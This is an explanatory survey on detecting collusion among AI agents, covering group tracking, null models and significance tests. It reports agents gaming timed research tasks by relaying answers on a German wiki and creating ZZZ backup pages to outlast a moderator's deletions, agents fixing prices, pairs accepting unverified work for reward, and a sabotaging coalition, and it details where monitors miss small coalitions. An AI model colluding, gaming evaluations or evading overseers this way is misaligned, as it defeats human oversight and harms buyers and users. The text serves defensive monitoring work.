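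Rules that require a stable core can be stricter than they sound. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026) requires that the smaller of two groups lie entirely inside the larger, with at least two members in common. A group can lose or gain members and still count as the same group, but if one member leaves and another joins in the same snapshot, neither group contains the other and the rule treats them as different groups. It would lose track of the group of ten the first time a member was replaced. Other methods in Rossetti and Cazabet's survey follow only the most central members. That suits a group with a lasting coordinator, but fails if the coordinator's run ends.

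Recent overlap can work for agents whose runs end at different times, if the snapshots are short enough. If each run lasts $r$ snapshots, about $1/r$ of the group is replaced each time, and the overlap is

$$J = \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

With an overlap threshold of 0.5, runs have to last more than three snapshots, so agents that run for an hour would need snapshots shorter than 20 minutes. If the whole team restarts at once, the overlap between the old and new instances is zero whatever the snapshot length.

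For this reason, the operator should match groups by lineage where possible, counting an instance and the successor that takes over its memory as one member. A team that restarts with its memories intact then has an overlap of 1. The operator can use the log of inherited memories described earlier to do this matching.

New agents may join a coalition by reading a message board, without inheriting any earlier member's memory. Only a shared channel or goal would then connect them to the earlier members. A channel is easy to log, but it is weak evidence that the group is the same if hundreds of agents use it. A goal can stay the same when the channel changes, but the operator has to infer it from the agents' messages or actions, and many honest agents may share it.

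The operator does not have to commit to one definition. Cazabet and Rossetti describe an event graph, in which each node is a community at a particular time and each arrow points to a possible continuation. An operator could label every arrow with the overlap, the number of inherited memories and the shared channels. Investigators could then apply a different threshold or definition later without rebuilding the record.

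### When collusion survives the loss of a partner

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether replacing one member of a coalition ends the collusion, using pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work. In each episode, both agents looked for bugs in a piece of code and then judged whether the other had reached the right answer. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of it. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages were limited to 200 characters, so an agent could obey the rule only by rejecting its partner's work.

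The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and since their partners were usually right, accepting usually earned points. An episode counted as collusion if both agents accepted. Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second such episode and resumed it under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. In one condition, a new agent with no memory of the earlier episodes replaced one of the two.

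The table shows what happened in the next five episodes when the newcomer was the same model as the remaining colluder. Collusion counted as having formed again once both agents had accepted in two more episodes.

| Result | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward: remaining colluder accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| No reward: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
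| Reward continues: collusion forms again with one colluder kept | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 13 of 15 runs |
| Reward continues: collusion forms with both agents new | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

Without the reward, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining colluder kept breaking the rule by itself. Collusion often returned when the reward was present, and for two of the models it did so more often than it formed between two new agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, whereas two new agents colluded in 38 of 90.

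Stopping the reward without replacing either agent also failed to end collusion. After a notice that rewards had ended, both agents still accepted in 56% of GPT-6-Luna's episodes, 100% of DeepSeek's and 97% of Gemini's. Wiping both agents' memories at that point ended collusion in every history. When only the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons for earlier verdicts were deleted, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

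A tracker could easily misread these replacements. The newcomer took its predecessor's name, so a monitor that identified agents by name would record the same pair throughout. A monitor that used instance numbers would compare {A, B} with {A, C} and find an overlap of 1/3. With a threshold of 0.5, it would record a new group, whether or not collusion had resumed. The messages wouldn't show whether it had, because the agents exchanged two rounds of messages in every episode regardless of their verdicts. An operator would need to log the verdicts too, for example as edges between agents that accept each other's work without the required evidence.

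The monitor may therefore need to track carriers as well as groups. A carrier is an agent that has colluded before and still has the memory of it. Suppose A leaves the pair and joins a team with C, D, E and F. The overlap between the old pair and the new team is only 1/6, so the team would count as unrelated under most thresholds. A list of carriers would still show that one member had colluded before, and the operator could read that agent's messages first. After a restart, the list should include whichever agent has the memory. The operator could take an agent off the list after completely wiping its memory.

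A carrier list has to stay narrow to be useful. If five colluders moved to five different teams of ten, treating every teammate as suspect would put 50 agents under investigation, though only five had a known history of collusion.

The experiment may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Every agent also kept its full history, while deployed agents may keep only summaries. The misconduct was also mild, because the agents were ignoring a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluders read the full logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Fixing the rule would have been better than replacing the agents.

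Cahyono didn't replace the second original colluder, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit could survive a complete change of members. The newcomers never accepted unverified work when there was no reward, which suggests that talking to a colluder was not enough to pass the habit on. With the reward, they accepted it in 40% to 79% of their verdicts, depending on the model, so a newcomer might already have picked up the habit by the time the last original colluder would have been replaced.

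## Testing whether a group could have arisen by chance

Clustering algorithms find groups even in networks whose edges are random. According to *Community detection in networks* (2016), these false groups come from random fluctuations in the edges, and most algorithms can't assess whether their results are significant. The fluctuations matter most in networks with few edges, which usually include snapshots that cover a short time.

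A high modularity score doesn't show that the groups are real either. Suppose 100 agents form a ring in which each has ties only to its two neighbours. The ring looks the same from every agent's position, so it has no natural groups. But if we cut it into ten arcs of ten agents, each arc contains nine of the 100 edges, and its agents' degrees add up to 20 of the ring's 200. The modularity is 10 × (9/100 − (20/200)²) = 0.8, far above the 0.357 of the two triangles in the first section.

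*Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) describes a way to correct for this. The analyst generates many random networks, finds the best division of each, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. The z-score then gives the distance between the real network's score and that mean:

$$z = \frac{Q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the real network scores 0.45 and the random ones average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.02, $z$ is only 0.5. If the random ones average 0.30 with the same standard deviation, $z$ is 7.5.

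A z-score for the whole network is little help in finding a coalition of five agents, because honest teams alone would make most agent networks differ from random ones. *Statistical significance of communities in networks* (Lancichinetti, Radicchi and Ramasco, 2009) instead tests one community at a time. It defines a community's significance as the probability that a clustering algorithm would find such a group in a random network.

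That definition takes into account that the algorithm has searched for the group. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and each pair has a 1% chance of a tie. The chance that five particular agents have at least six of their ten possible ties is about one in five billion. But there are 8.25 trillion ways to choose five agents, so about 1,670 sets will have that many ties by chance. A set with all ten ties would be much better evidence, because the expected number of such sets arising by chance is less than one ten-millionth.

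### What the common null models keep fixed

A null model produces randomized copies of the data that keep some features of the log and scramble others. The operator runs the same analysis on the real log and on $B$ copies. If $b$ of the copies score at least as high as the real log, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If nine of 1,999 randomized copies match or exceed the real score, the p-value is 10/2,000, or 0.005. Features that the copies share with the real data cannot explain a low p-value, so the choice of null model determines which explanations the test can rule out.

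| Null model | What it keeps | What it scrambles | What a low p-value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | Each agent's number of ties | Who has ties to whom | Some agents have closer ties than their activity explains |
| Shuffling times | Who contacts whom and how often, and how many events happen at each moment | When each contact happens | Particular agents act closer together in time than the overall rhythm explains |
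| Shuffling agent labels | The time and place of every event, and each agent's number of events | Which agent caused which event | Particular agents appear together more, or less, than their activity explains |

Rewiring swaps the ends of ties between agents. If A is tied to B and C is tied to D, the swap ties A to D and C to B instead. Each agent keeps the same number of ties in every rewired copy, so a busy agent doesn't look like part of a group just because it has many ties. Modularity makes a similar comparison using a formula instead of copies.

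Shuffling timestamps can mislead an operator when agents are short-lived. Two agents that ran only on Monday morning will look synchronized if the shuffle spreads their actions over the whole week. Swapping timestamps only between events in the same hour avoids this, but the test can then detect only coordination on timescales shorter than an hour.

Shuffling labels has a similar weakness. An agent often makes several edits in a row, and shuffling scatters them across the log. Ordinary work sessions will therefore make the real log differ from the shuffled copies, even if the agents act independently.

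An operator will usually test many groups at once. With 1,000 harmless groups and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance, and trying three window lengths could raise that to about 150. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrects for this, but with 1,000 groups the threshold falls to 0.00005, and the operator needs at least 19,999 randomized copies to get a p-value that low. It is simpler to record the highest score that any group reaches in each copy, at any window length. A real group then has to score higher than the best random groups. A group that passes may still be an honest team, which the next section covers.

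### Why persistence needs its own null model

These tests can show that a group is unusual in one snapshot, but not that it lasts unusually long. Some groups persist by chance. Suppose an algorithm randomly divides 100 agents into ten new groups of ten for each snapshot. The groups in one snapshot contain 1,200 trios of agents. On average, about nine of those trios will be together again in the next snapshot, but only 0.07 will be together in both of the next two.

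That calculation assumes that the snapshots are independent, but they often aren't. If one-hour windows start every 12 minutes, a burst of messages that lasts one minute appears in about five successive windows. The tracker would record a group that lasted five snapshots, although its members acted together only once. Temporal smoothness and a low matching threshold can also make recorded groups last longer. The operator should therefore put each randomized copy through the same windows, clustering and matching as the real log, and compare how long the groups last.

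The operator also has to decide what to scramble. Rewiring each snapshot separately keeps every agent's activity in that snapshot but destroys nearly all repeated ties. Two agents that exchange messages today will often do so again tomorrow, so almost any working relationship would look statistically significant when tested against this null model.

A stricter version swaps endpoints between ties but keeps the snapshots in which each tie is active. If A and B were in contact in snapshots 1, 2 and 5, the pair that replaces them is in contact in those same snapshots. Ties then repeat as often as in the real log, so a low p-value suggests that the lasting ties are concentrated within one group.

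Shuffling the order of the snapshots is easier and keeps each snapshot intact, but it tests only whether groups change gradually. A coalition that appears in every snapshot will still appear in every one after shuffling, so this test can miss the most persistent groups.

### A null model for several indicators

Two agents may be slightly too similar in several ways, none of which is suspicious by itself. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, published a method in October 2026 for combining such evidence. They tested it on Twitter accounts, using three indicators: reposts, hashtags and links. The method works as follows:

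1. For each indicator, measure how similar the items are that two accounts used, giving more weight to rare items.
2. Create random accounts with the same activity as the real ones by drawing items from the list of everything that all the accounts used.
3. Compare the real pair with 100,000 random pairs and calculate a p-value.
4. Combine the pair's p-values for the three indicators, by taking either the lowest or the product.
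5. Combine the results for all of an account's partners into one score, and rank the accounts.

The second step approximates a shuffle that would preserve every account's activity and every item's popularity exactly. The full shuffle was too slow, so the approximation preserves each item's popularity only on average.

The similarity expected by chance depends heavily on how active the accounts are. In data on a Cuban influence campaign, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active one. Very active accounts use many popular hashtags, so they resemble each other by chance. The median similarity was about 0.2 for random pairs with ten hashtag uses each, but above 0.9 for pairs with 500 uses each. A monitor with a fixed similarity threshold would therefore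 keep flagging the busiest agents.

They tested eight versions of the method on nine influence campaigns with labelled accounts. The table shows the AUC of three versions on some of the campaigns. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Campaign | Lowest p-value only | All p-values multiplied | Number of suspicious partners |
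|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UAE | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| China 1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Iran 6 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Combining evidence usually helped, but for Iran 6 it ranked ordinary users as more suspicious than those in the campaign. An operator without labels could not know beforehand whether combining evidence would help.

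Multiplying p-values also exaggerates the evidence. If a pair has p-values of 0.04 and 0.05 on two indicators, the product is 0.002, but an unrelated pair would get a product that low about 1.4% of the time even if the indicators were independent. Silva and colleagues therefore describe the combined values as uncalibrated and use them only for ranking.

The exaggeration grows with the number of partners. An honest agent that shares objects with 100 others and has an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 with each has a product of about $10^{-30}$. A colluder that has the lowest possible p-value, about $10^{-5}$, with each of four partners has a product of only about $10^{-20}$, so the honest agent ranks as more suspicious. Counting only partners whose p-values are below a strict cut-off largely avoids this problem. In the tests, this method did almost as well as multiplication, and lowering the cut-off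 from 0.05 to 0.001 made little difference.

The filters would make small coalitions hard to find. The method kept only accounts with at least ten posts containing the relevant kind of item, and only items used by at least ten accounts. A private file shared by five colluders would therefore be removed before the test began. The filters removed about half of the campaign accounts and more than 96% of the controls, so campaign accounts made up almost half of those the method ranked. Colluders will probably be much rarer in an operator's logs, so a larger share of the alarms will be false.

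The method also ignores time, so two agents that used the same files a month apart look as similar as two that used them within a minute. An operator could apply it separately to each snapshot, but many agents would then have too few actions to pass the filters.

### The wiki incident

Researchers can try such tests on the public record of the 2026 wiki incident. DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents from OpenAI began using it to exchange messages. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks with several rounds of questions. The Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published its report on September 4.

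According to that report, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 472*, the agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. They passed answers and source links between groups working on the same questions. Murtuza mentions one agent that sacrificed its own performance to help another that had fallen behind.

The dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

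| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents make their first edit on DseWiki |
| June 2 | A volunteer moderator notices the messages and begins removing them |
| June 16 | Activity rises sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents create backup pages with names starting with ZZZ, because the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order |
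| June 21 | Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appear |
| June 22 | The agents stop editing |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

Accounts of the incident differ on the number of edits and how long the activity lasted. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 for DseWiki and 18,000 for all the sites in the original report. Murtuza says the activity lasted six weeks, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives roughly two months. The difference in duration may depend on whether the period is measured from the first edit on DseWiki or from the earlier tests.

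The number of agents is even less certain. They used more than 3,700 names, but Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents named themselves, so this is not a count of separate agents.

The record is also incomplete, so two agents with no connection on DseWiki might still have exchanged messages elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the investigators later added ten more websites to their report, and that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14. Most of these finds were small, and independent researchers had not confirmed many of them.

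### A test that could give only one answer

To check whether different agents edited close together in time, Murtuza took every pair of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counted the pairs by different agents, known as cross-agent pairs. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times, repeating the count after each shuffle.

The first version of the test mistakenly left out every pair by the same agent, because Murtuza had reused code that removed those pairs to draw a network of different agents. It gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. The total number of pairs and the number of cross-agent pairs were both 2,286,667, which revealed the mistake.

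This test could not fail, because the real order can never score lower than a shuffled one, whether or not the agents coordinated. Suppose A, B and A again edit a page within an hour, forming the pairs A–B, B–A and A–A. Before shuffling, the faulty code removes A–A because both edits have the same author. The two remaining pairs are both cross-agent, so the count is two, the highest possible. Shuffling the names to A, A, B turns the first pair into A–A, and the count falls to one.

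If the test keeps all three pairs, every order of the names gives two cross-agent pairs out of three, so the real order scores the same as the shuffled ones. This is the right result, because three edits by two agents are too few to show whether they coordinated.

The reported p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Any real count above all the shuffled ones would have given this value, however far above them it was.

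### Why the corrected test had little power

The corrected test chose the pairs without looking at the authors. Its main version covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out eight pages that nearly every visitor edited. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 were cross-agent pairs, or 88.55%. The difference from the shuffled data was statistically significant, but there were fewer cross-agent pairs than expected. The result was similar whatever the minimum number of edits:

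| Minimum edits per agent | Pairs of edits | Cross-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

Murtuza's explanation is that agents often built long pages of links by making several edits in a row in one session. The most active agents returned to their own pages most often, so the share of cross-agent pairs fell as the minimum rose.

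The test could hardly have detected coordination in any case. If 606 agents are equally active, two randomly chosen edits have the same author about once in 606 times. After the names are shuffled, about 99.8% of the 27,162 pairs would therefore be by different agents, and only about 45 would be by the same agent. Even perfect coordination could add at most about 45 pairs by different agents. Ten edits in a row by one agent on one page create 45 same-agent pairs, enough to cancel that increase.

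The real data had 3,110 same-agent pairs, about 70 times the number expected. Some of these pairs may have come from different agents, because the test treats each self-given name as one agent. If several copies of a model chose the same name, messages between them would count as one agent's session.

The total would also be the same whether 50 cross-agent pairs of edits came from the same two agents or from 100 different ones. An operator looking for a coalition would do better to merge each agent's consecutive edits and then count how many pages each pair of agents has in common. The 606 agents could form 183,315 pairs, so there were on average only 0.13 cross-agent pairs of edits for each pair of agents. A few agents that edited many of the same pages would stand out in a count of shared pages.

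Murtuza suggests that future work use the Quadratic Assignment Procedure, a test for tables that record the ties between each pair of agents. It shuffles the rows and columns in the same order, which keeps each agent's ties together. An operator could use it to check whether agents that edit close together also tend to mention each other.

Including the eight excluded pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so eight of 2,655 pages produced about 95% of all the pairs. It also raised the cross-agent share from 88.55% to 95.17%. One of the eight was probably the wiki's front page, which 342 agents had edited. Murtuza first removed these pages from the whole study, but the front page was central to the agents' struggle with the moderator, so Murtuza later restored them for everything except the network, clustering and pair analyses.

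### A small p-value from the wrong comparison

Murtuza also compared the number of edits to a page in the seven days before and after the moderator deleted it. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits after deletion ($p \approx 10^{-107}$), which Murtuza interprets as evidence that deletion usually discouraged further activity on a page.

That may be true, but the test doesn't account for the overall decline in activity. The agents stopped editing on June 22, so a page deleted on June 20 would probably have had fewer edits in the following week even if deletion had no effect. A better null model would compare edits to deleted pages with edits to similar surviving pages over the same days.

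Murtuza turned the mistakes in the study into a checklist for similar work:

| Advice | What happened with the wiki data |
|---|---|
| Choose the pairs before looking at who the agents are | The first test could give only one answer |
| Test for differences in both directions, and report the direction | The significant result pointed away from coordination |
| Allow one edit to have several labels | Four kinds of behaviour had a count of zero when each edit could have only one |
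| Label the edits before removing inactive agents | Pages edited only by brief visitors dropped out of the analysis |
| Look for hubs, but exclude them only where necessary | Eight pages multiplied the number of pairs by 20 |
| Have people read a sample of the flagged edits | The first keyword search missed nearly all the messages |
| Check that data from different files matches | At first, none of 5,217 deletions matched a page |
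| Examine every column in the data | An unused column already linked 62 edits to the deletions they reversed |

### Messages that the total did not reveal

Murtuza also searched the text of the edits for communication between agents. The first search, for general words such as "message", "send" and "reply", flagged only 33 of 13,692 edits. It still flagged only 33 after the front page, where agents had exchanged many messages, was back in the data. Samples of the text showed that the agents used other words, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and often signed their messages.

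A search for these terms flagged 4,320 edits, or 31.6%. In a sample of 132 flagged edits, all contained at least one of the terms Murtuza considered most reliable. Some may still have been notes an agent wrote for itself, and the sample doesn't show how many messages the search missed.

Other evidence indicates that agents responded to each other. Of the flagged edits, 73% directly followed a different agent's edit to the same page within 24 hours, compared with 61.9% of all edits. Agents using 53 names also recreated pages that the moderator had deleted.

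The agents were therefore relaying information on a large scale, even though the test of nearby edits suggested otherwise. Both results can be correct, because an agent could spend most of its edits on its own page of links and still leave answers there for others. An operator relying on the total alone would have concluded that the agents were mostly working separately.

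## Telling collusion from ordinary teamwork

A group may be a team doing its job even if every statistical test shows that its behavior is unlikely to be chance. Good teammates exchange many messages, share files and keep the same partners, which are the patterns a tracker looks for. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments that include a legitimate team a tracker could mistake for a coalition, and colluders it could easily miss.

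### A busy team and silent colluders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently.

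With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because about half of its flaws were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The team's members also built their own tools and specialized in particular types of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles.

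If all 45 agents used the forum, a graph that links every two agents who used it would link all 990 pairs. The reviews would add direct links, and the group would persist in the graph because the agents kept finding flaws at a steady rate for a long time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* compares this team with the agents that attacked Hugging Face using exploits that others had posted on their message board. Both groups pooled their discoveries in one place. A graph of contacts doesn't record that Anthropic had asked for the first group's search or that nobody had authorized the second's.

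The model an honest team runs on also affects how dense the team looks. In another experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. The typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files with Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but agents running Claude Sonnet 5 regularly edited each other's files. If an operator drew edges between agents that shared files, switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 might make dozens of dense groups appear, even though the assignments hadn't changed.

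The opposite error, missing real colluders, is likely in Anthropic's pricing experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

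In the second version, the interaction graph has no edges between sellers. An operator could add edges between sellers that charge the same price, but honest sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price, close to what they pay. If the wholesale price is 10, three sellers that all charge 10.01 and three that all charge 15.00 produce the same graph, so the operator needs the price level to tell which group is harming buyers.

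Copies of one model can also make the same choices without communicating. When 30 agents started work on the game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". A coordination network would join these 18 agents with 153 edges. Giving rare objects more weight would make the error worse, because a name used by only 18 of 10,000 agents would look very distinctive. Shuffling the log wouldn't reveal the error either, since the shuffled copies don't reproduce the agents' shared habits. Agents can even act alike while working against each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered their own rewards.

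### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose an operator tracks 10,000 groups, of which five are colluding. The detector catches 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On average, it flags 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 colluding groups and 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200 honest ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the groups collude, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of the honest groups, the share of alarms that are right is

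$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be right, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one false alarm for every 2,200 honest groups. Catching more colluders barely helps, because a detector that caught all five would still raise 200 false alarms.

Comparing the groups with the assigned teams helps much more. Suppose that 9,495 of the honest groups lie inside an assigned team and 500 do not, while four of the five colluding groups cut across teams. If the operator investigates only flagged groups that fit no team, about ten false alarms and 3.6 true ones remain. A second check that keeps 80% of the colluding groups and 5% of the honest ones would improve the result again:

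| Procedure | Colluding groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Only groups that fit no assigned team | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| The same, with a second check | 2.9 | 0.5 | 85% |

These figures are optimistic in two ways. Groups that fit no team are unusual, so the detector may flag more of them. If it flagged 10% of the honest groups instead of 2%, there would be 50 false alarms after the comparison with teams, and only about 7% of alarms would be right. The table also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but honest groups, the second check removes few false alarms.

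The comparison should use the share of a group's members that belong to one team, not the overlap score used for tracking. Five specialists within Anthropic's team of 45 have an overlap score of only 5/45, or 0.11, with the whole team, so they would seem to match no team even though all five belong to it.

Teammates can collude too, so it would be a mistake to clear every group that matches an assigned team. In Cahyono's experiment, the two agents in each colluding pair had been assigned to check each other's work, so this rule would have cleared every pair. An operator could first investigate groups that weren't assigned to work together, then apply a stricter threshold to assigned teams or check a random sample of them.

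### What a second check requires

A second check can use the results of the agents' work, their messages or the computations inside their models. The operator needs different access for each:

| Evidence | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Assigned teams | A current list of which instances work on which tasks |
| Outcomes | A numerical goal for the task, the options each agent had and each agent's share of the result |
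| Messages | The text of all channels, including private ones |
| Similarity of internal states | The internal states of every agent at many moments, and control over what the agents read |
| Probes for collusion | The internal states, plus labelled examples of collusion and of honest groups that resemble it |

A company that rents a closed model through an online service usually gets only the model's output, so methods that use internal states are mainly for AI developers and operators who run models with downloadable weights.

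### Measuring what collusion costs

*Colosseum* judges agents by comparing what they did with what they could have achieved. Its tasks have an explicit goal, such as assigning software work efficiently, and each agent controls some of the decisions. If $F$ is the score for the team's goal, $x^*$ is the best set of decisions and $\tilde{x}$ is the set the agents chose, the regret is

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x})$$

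Honest agents that coordinate badly also cause regret, so *Colosseum* measures who bears the loss as well. For each agent $i$, it holds everyone else's decisions fixed and asks how much more reward the agent could have earned by choosing differently:

$$\delta_i = \max_{a} \, r_i(a, \tilde{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde{x})$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, $a$ is an action it could have taken, and $\tilde{x}_{-i}$ stands for the others' decisions. The coalition advantage is the average $\delta_i$ of the agents outside the coalition minus the average of those inside it. Suppose A and B are the suspected coalition and could have earned 0 and 1 points more, while C and D could each have earned 3 more. The coalition advantage is then 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

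An operator needs to measure both total regret and the coalition's advantage. In a simulated hospital, one agent moved supplies between departments. When a coalition that included this agent was told to benefit quietly, it usually gained an advantage, but total regret stayed at the level of honest teams. When the coalition was told to damage the system even if it hurt itself, total regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coalition also lost, so an operator who measured only its advantage could have missed the sabotage.

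The main experiment tested whether a private channel leads to collusion. The researchers gave one to two randomly chosen agents and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. In one version the prompts didn't mention collusion, and in the other they told the pair to maximize its own combined reward. A language model also rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

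| Change compared with no private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Conversation rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The increase in advantage among 11 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32% of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant increase when the researchers tested it on 50 problems, but they had chosen it because its first result was high.

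The conversation ratings rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average. This small increase could reflect collusive talk that had little effect on the agents' actions. It may also partly reflect ordinary teamwork, because on one of the three rating scales a score of 2 meant mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation". *Colosseum* quotes one private conversation from the version without an instruction, in which an agent simply suggested that the two avoid doing the same task.

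*Colosseum* also assumes that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. A tracker could supply candidate groups, and the operator could calculate the advantage of each. Some honest groups would have a large advantage by luck or because they chose their tasks first, so the operator would need to compare each group's advantage with that of randomly chosen groups.

Many deployed agents have goals that no single number measures well, and choosing the wrong number can make collusion look like success. In the wiki incident, sharing answers could raise the agents' scores but not lower them. An operator who measured regret by those scores would see an improvement, even though the test no longer measured what each agent could do alone. Total profit would be similarly misleading for the pricing agents, so the operator would have to count the cost to buyers.

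### Grouping agents by their internal states

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, build a network from these numbers instead of from messages. The weight of the edge between agents $i$ and $j$ is the mutual information between their hidden states:

$$M_{ij} = H(H_i) + H(H_j) - H(H_i, H_j)$$

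$H_i$ is the hidden state of agent $i$, and $H(\cdot)$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. If each state is a fair coin flip, the mutual information is one bit when the two always match and zero when they are independent.

The method then looks for the division into two groups, $A$ and $B$, with the lowest normalized cut:

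$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

The cut is the total weight of the edges between the groups, and the volume of a group is the sum of its members' edge weights, with internal edges counted twice. Suppose agents P and Q share 0.8 bits, R and S share 0.8, and every other pair shares 0.2. Separating P and Q from R and S cuts four edges with a total weight of 0.8. Each side has a volume of 2.4, so the normalized cut is 0.67. The first division is better than separating P from the other three because its normalized cut is lower than the 1.33 for the second.

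Checking every division would take too long for many agents. The method therefore approximates the best one by calculating the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ lists each agent's total edge weight on its diagonal. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, known as the Fiedler vector, contains one number per agent. Agents with positive numbers go into one group and those with negative numbers into the other. Repeating the procedure inside each group finds smaller ones.

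Any network can be cut in two, so Berg and colleagues also calculate the average mutual information within the groups divided by the average between them. This ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the example. A ratio near 1 means the division isn't meaningful.

One test of the method used 12 small neural networks that learned by trial and error. The rewards divided these agents into three groups of four, and each group into two pairs. In four of five runs, the first cut kept all three groups whole, and further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. In another test, two agents swapped groups partway through training. The average reward dipped briefly and recovered, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

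These results show that the method can find and follow teams, but the teams were not colluding. The agents were doing what they were rewarded for. Members of a group also received the same target as an input, which may explain much of the similarity in their hidden states. Although the average reward returned to normal after the swap, a record of which agents chose the same action would probably have revealed the new groups too.

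In a further experiment, Berg and colleagues trained agents separately, with no contact, to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, so clustering the agents by behaviour found three groups. These groups also appeared in the agents' hidden states when all the agents received the same inputs, but not when each received different random inputs (a ratio of 1.01).

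An operator can rarely give working agents unrelated inputs. Honest teammates read the same documents, and competing sellers read the same price list, so their hidden states may be related whether or not they collude.

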